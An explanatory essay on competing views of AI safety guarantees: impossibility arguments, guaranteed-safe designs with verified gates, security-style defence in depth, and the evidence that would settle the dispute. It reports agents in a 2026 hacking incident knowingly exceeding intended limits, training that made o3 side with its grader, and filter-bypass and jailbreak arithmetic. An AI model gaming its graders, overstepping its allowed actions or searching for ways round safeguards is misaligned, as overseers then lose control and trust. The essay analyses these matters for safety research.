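People who disagree about whether a trained network can be reliably safe often mean different things by "reliably". Some mean that the network never fails in a specified way. Others mean that its failure rate in ordinary use stays below a stated limit. Waymo's crash figures measure this kind of rate. The strictest rate-based standard requires the rate to stay below the limit even while someone searches for inputs that make the network fail.

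If a billion people each make ten requests a day and a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, it gives 10,000 harmful answers a day. For one harmful answer a year, the rate would have to fall to one in 3.65 trillion. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 11 trillion requests without a failure, or about three years of everyone's use. The kind of harm matters as much as the rate, because 10,000 usable recipes for a poison each day would be a disaster, while the same number of rude answers would be a nuisance.

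A model's failure rate per request is much less informative when someone is attacking the model, because attackers search for failures and reuse the ones they find. If one in a million variations of a prompt gets past the model's safeguards, an attacker who tries a million at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then publish it, and it may work for everyone until the developer responds.

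### Safer, but never safe

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that the most powerful AI systems must never fail and that nobody can guarantee they won't. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that keeps improving itself. He accepts that some cases are easy, since anyone can check a tic-tac-toe program by reading its source code. In the worst case, he expects humanity to get only one chance. He thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible, and the best he hopes for is "Safer AI".

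Part of his argument concerns the burden of proof. He could find no proof or rigorous argument that people can control such a system, even in principle. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who is himself very pessimistic. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

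*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, gives two reasons why nobody can prove a system 100% safe: deductive systems have limits, and AI acts in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. Both points are correct, but the second applies equally to bridges and to the seL4 kernel, whose proof assumes that the hardware works. That point counts against AI in particular only if AI needs certainty more than other technologies do.

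*Designing for perpetual control* quotes a 2024 remark in which Yampolskiy also compares a self-changing AI that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because no known law rules out such an AI as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. If the risk of disaster is a constant 1% a year, disaster is 63% likely within a century and certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. Lasting safety therefore requires the risk to fall fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Nobody knows whether it would for a system that rewrites itself.

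He concludes that training general superintelligence should be permanently banned and that narrow tools should be built for specific problems instead. The notes to *Don't Build Gods*, his 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, describe his figure of over 99% for the probability of human extinction as an impossibility claim, not a calibrated forecast.

Großmann also thinks no general guarantee is available, but his reasons apply to the systems people already use. He argues that near-perfect alignment is not good enough, because rare failures add up over millions of uses, a system that copies itself can spread a failure, and competition may favour systems that persist over systems that behave well.

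He adds that a system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of agents, built from models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude, achieved business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. As Großmann admits, such studies do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may partly have exposed faults their members already had.

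Großmann wants developers and institutions to watch continuously for harm, respond quickly and hold whoever deploys an agent accountable for it. He does not propose a ban. He also accepts that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, which puts him closer to practical engineers than his paper's title suggests.

### Safety from the design

Other researchers would make safety a consequence of how a system is built. Melo and colleagues, who want every AI system to halt, propose a filter around the network:

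```
answer = network(input)
if the judge approves (input, answer):   output answer
otherwise:                               output a fixed answer that the judge approves
```

This system can never output an answer that the judge rejects, whatever the network does, but it needs extra computing and gives some useless answers. As Melo and colleagues say, the hard part is writing the judge. An agent that acts in a loop needs further safeguards, because a judge that checks one step at a time may miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues propose forcing such an agent to finish within a fixed number of steps in one of perhaps 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

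*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious plan. A *guaranteed safe* system has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always complies or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ideally, the public would decide how much risk to accept.

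They argue that tests cannot provide enough confidence in a trained network's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker may always be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

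A simplified insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network proposes each dose, the specification is that blood sugar must not fall below 70, and the world model is that each unit of insulin lowers it by 30 to 60. A small program between the network and the pump allows a dose only if

```
current level − 60 × dose ≥ 70
```

At a glucose level of 190 mg/dL, the limit is two units of insulin. A one-line proof shows that this limit keeps the patient above 70 mg/dL whatever dose the network proposes, so nobody has to verify the network.

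Suppose exercise makes the patient more sensitive, so that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 80. Two units then take it from 190 to 30, which could kill. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be conservative where feasible. Assuming a drop of up to 100 per unit would cut the limit to 1.2 units, which is safer but treats high blood sugar more slowly. Doctors can measure how patients respond to insulin, but the makers of a general assistant would have to model what people do with its advice.

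Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer engineers to list the specific dangers they worry about and work on those directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that proofs will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls these the two most substantive published criticisms. Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. In the pump example, it replaces a question about a whole network with a question about a single number, though the advantage shrinks as the world model grows.

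Dalrymple ran the idea's best-known public programme, Safeguarded AI, for ARIA, a British research funding agency. He has since cancelled its machine-learning part because, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary AI models would probably soon have the abilities it was meant to develop. The £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

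His successor, Nora Ammann, revised the programme's aims in May 2026. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". Timely international agreement now looked less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The money will therefore go first to proofs about software, where proof already has a good record. The programme, which ends in late 2027, relies on AI to do much of the work, so Ammann also lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable" through 2030.

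### Good enough, as in security

Saxe thinks many people at AI companies regard alignment as a hard problem and software security as an easy one. In his view, neither has a complete solution, because both depend on unwritten social rules and changing surroundings, and both will need "good-enough engineering alongside formal guarantees". For security, he recommends combining many methods and shifting effort between them as conditions change.

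If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply, as with two layers of encryption. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 would then together miss one in a million.

An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request, and can adjust the request for each filter separately, needs about 2,000 attempts on average instead of a million. A weakness that both filters share would make the attack easier still. But 2,000 suspicious requests give the defender a good chance to notice the attack and repair the filters. A good-enough system depends on such monitoring and repair at least as much as on its initial failure rate.

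### Whether security is the right comparison

*Security Mindset* (2022), by a security engineer who writes as elspood, draws lessons for AI from two decades of security work. Every year, one client's website had the same flaw that let an attacker plant code in its pages. The developers kept adding patterns to a filter to block the latest attack instead of fixing how the pages displayed users' text. An intelligent attacker could get past the filter by trying something it didn't cover. The industry needed many examples before most developers understood the proper fix, and elspood fears that AI researchers may not survive their first example. After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, elspood had found practical methods for only about 80% of vulnerabilities in web applications.

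The essay also called formal proofs of security impossible, under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*. A commenter replied that the halting problem does not rule out such proofs. Elspood largely agreed, and added that alignment is in many ways a separate problem, which people might solve before they solve software security.

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects most of the comparison between AI and computer security that Eliezer Yudkowsky drew in the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In his 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope points out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer with little loss, or add together the changes from separate rounds of training, whereas swapping two steps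 of an encryption method usually produces nonsense or a serious vulnerability.

These examples show that networks survive careless changes. Surviving a search for weak points is different, and Gilmer and colleagues' networks failed at it.

Pope's better argument is that attackers adapt to a defence, but a training algorithm does not change itself to defeat a training method. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks therefore soon blocks almost none. But Pope considers a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time to be very close to a full solution.

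The 99% here refers to trained models, not requests. If each powerful model had a 1% chance of turning out badly and nobody could tell which ones had, a world with 100 of them would have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad one. Whether that is close to a solution depends on how much damage one bad model can do.

### Who searches for failures

Pope agrees that users attack models but denies that models attack themselves, noting that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards ways of breaking its own rules. He compares an AI to a person. Torture could make anyone act badly, but that does not make people evil, and they try to avoid being tortured. Likewise, an AI could be safe without being immune to every input if it avoids situations likely to corrupt it.

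Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admits that this is hard when developers do not know exactly what their reward system favours. Evidence since 2023 makes his advice less reassuring. Training can make a model side with its grader without anyone intending it, as Højmark and colleagues found with o3.

Agents can also search for ways around obstacles while they work. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside what people intended and took part anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". They seem to have been trying to finish a task, unlike the hostile superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears. But a capable agent may search persistently for a way around a safeguard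 that blocks its task, even if no human is attacking the safeguard. A single incident does not establish how often this happens.

### Failures that cannot be undone

*Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to break interviews with experts into premises and find where opposing arguments diverge. One comparison is between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers the risks manageable. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AIs could contain the damage done by a bad one. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

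The same pattern appeared across about 7,500 pairs of conflicting arguments about extinction. Of the basic disagreements, 40% were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. Language models made these classifications, which are open to question, but the result suggests that evidence could settle much of the dispute.

Security engineers have mostly dealt with failures that people can recover from. After Heartbleed, server owners installed the fix and replaced their keys. Elspood mentions the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. Each failure also taught engineers something about preventing the next. This makes Saxe's approach convincing for most of what AI systems do today. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for failures that nobody could recover from, because their rate would have to be extremely low before the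 first one happened, and ordinary testing cannot establish that.

Many harms fall between these extremes. Nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a poison, but people can still respond to it. Designers can also make more failures reversible. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), Yampolskiy has himself suggested systems that treat "undo" as a fundamental operation and keep people involved so they can say what they prefer. An agent could hold deleted files for a month or delay large payments by a day. Mistakes in those tasks would then do little harm, even if the agent made them fairly often.

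### What a checked boundary can stop

The program around the insulin pump limits what the network can do without making the network any better. It works because every harmful dose has to pass through a single check, which can detect it by simple arithmetic. Payments, deletions and access to other computers can have similar checks. *Containment Verification* (2026) acknowledges that such a guarantee excludes effects that bypass the check and does not cover whether what the AI says is true or manipulative.

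Gates are also better at judging single actions than whole plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce rules for AI agents. Only monitoring during operation was used in real products, and its guarantees covered one step or a few. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely. Rules translated automatically from ordinary language usually had correct syntax but often had the wrong meaning, so a verifier could enforce a rule that nobody intended.

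Information is much harder to contain than actions. In Großmann's example, hackers facing unfamiliar software ask an AI to explain the software's design, interpret logs and adapt code. Each request is acceptable, but together the answers may make the break-in possible. He also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that someone can construct a language model for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the theorems about verification, that result concerns a worst case.

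Yampolskiy expects confinement only to delay a superintelligence. That may well be right for a system that must talk to people, because a boundary that lets useful advice through can also let persuasion through. The objection is weaker for a narrow controller like the one in the pump, which can communicate only a dose.

### Evidence that would change minds

Decades without a disaster would do little to change Yampolskiy's view, because he considers safe superintelligence impossible, not just unlikely. A proof that a useful learning system keeps an important safety property through all its future changes would bear directly on that view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, leaves open whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent with assured safety, and whether that assurance could be more than probabilistic. Großmann's claims are easier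 to test, because they would look weaker if groups of agents proved as safe as their individual members and if serious harm fell while use grew.

The best evidence for guaranteed safe AI would be a world model of a fairly open setting, such as a hospital ward, whose limits held for years, including under attack. Hatfield-Dodds would be right if accidents kept happening in ways the models left out, while every proof remained valid.

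Elspood's essay suggests testing safety under attack by whether a system can go a year without anyone claiming a million-dollar reward for finding flaws in it. Elspood guesses that probably only a few substantial programs could pass. If a widely used model did, that would be strong evidence that security's poor record need not carry over to networks. Pope's view would be weaker if models often looked for chances to break their rules without prompting or pressure from a task, and stronger if the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured shrank as training methods improved.

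The clearest evidence against the good-enough approach would be a failure that nobody could repair, so its supporters have to learn from near misses. They could record how far each serious failure spread before someone stopped it, and check whether failures spread less or further as models become more capable.
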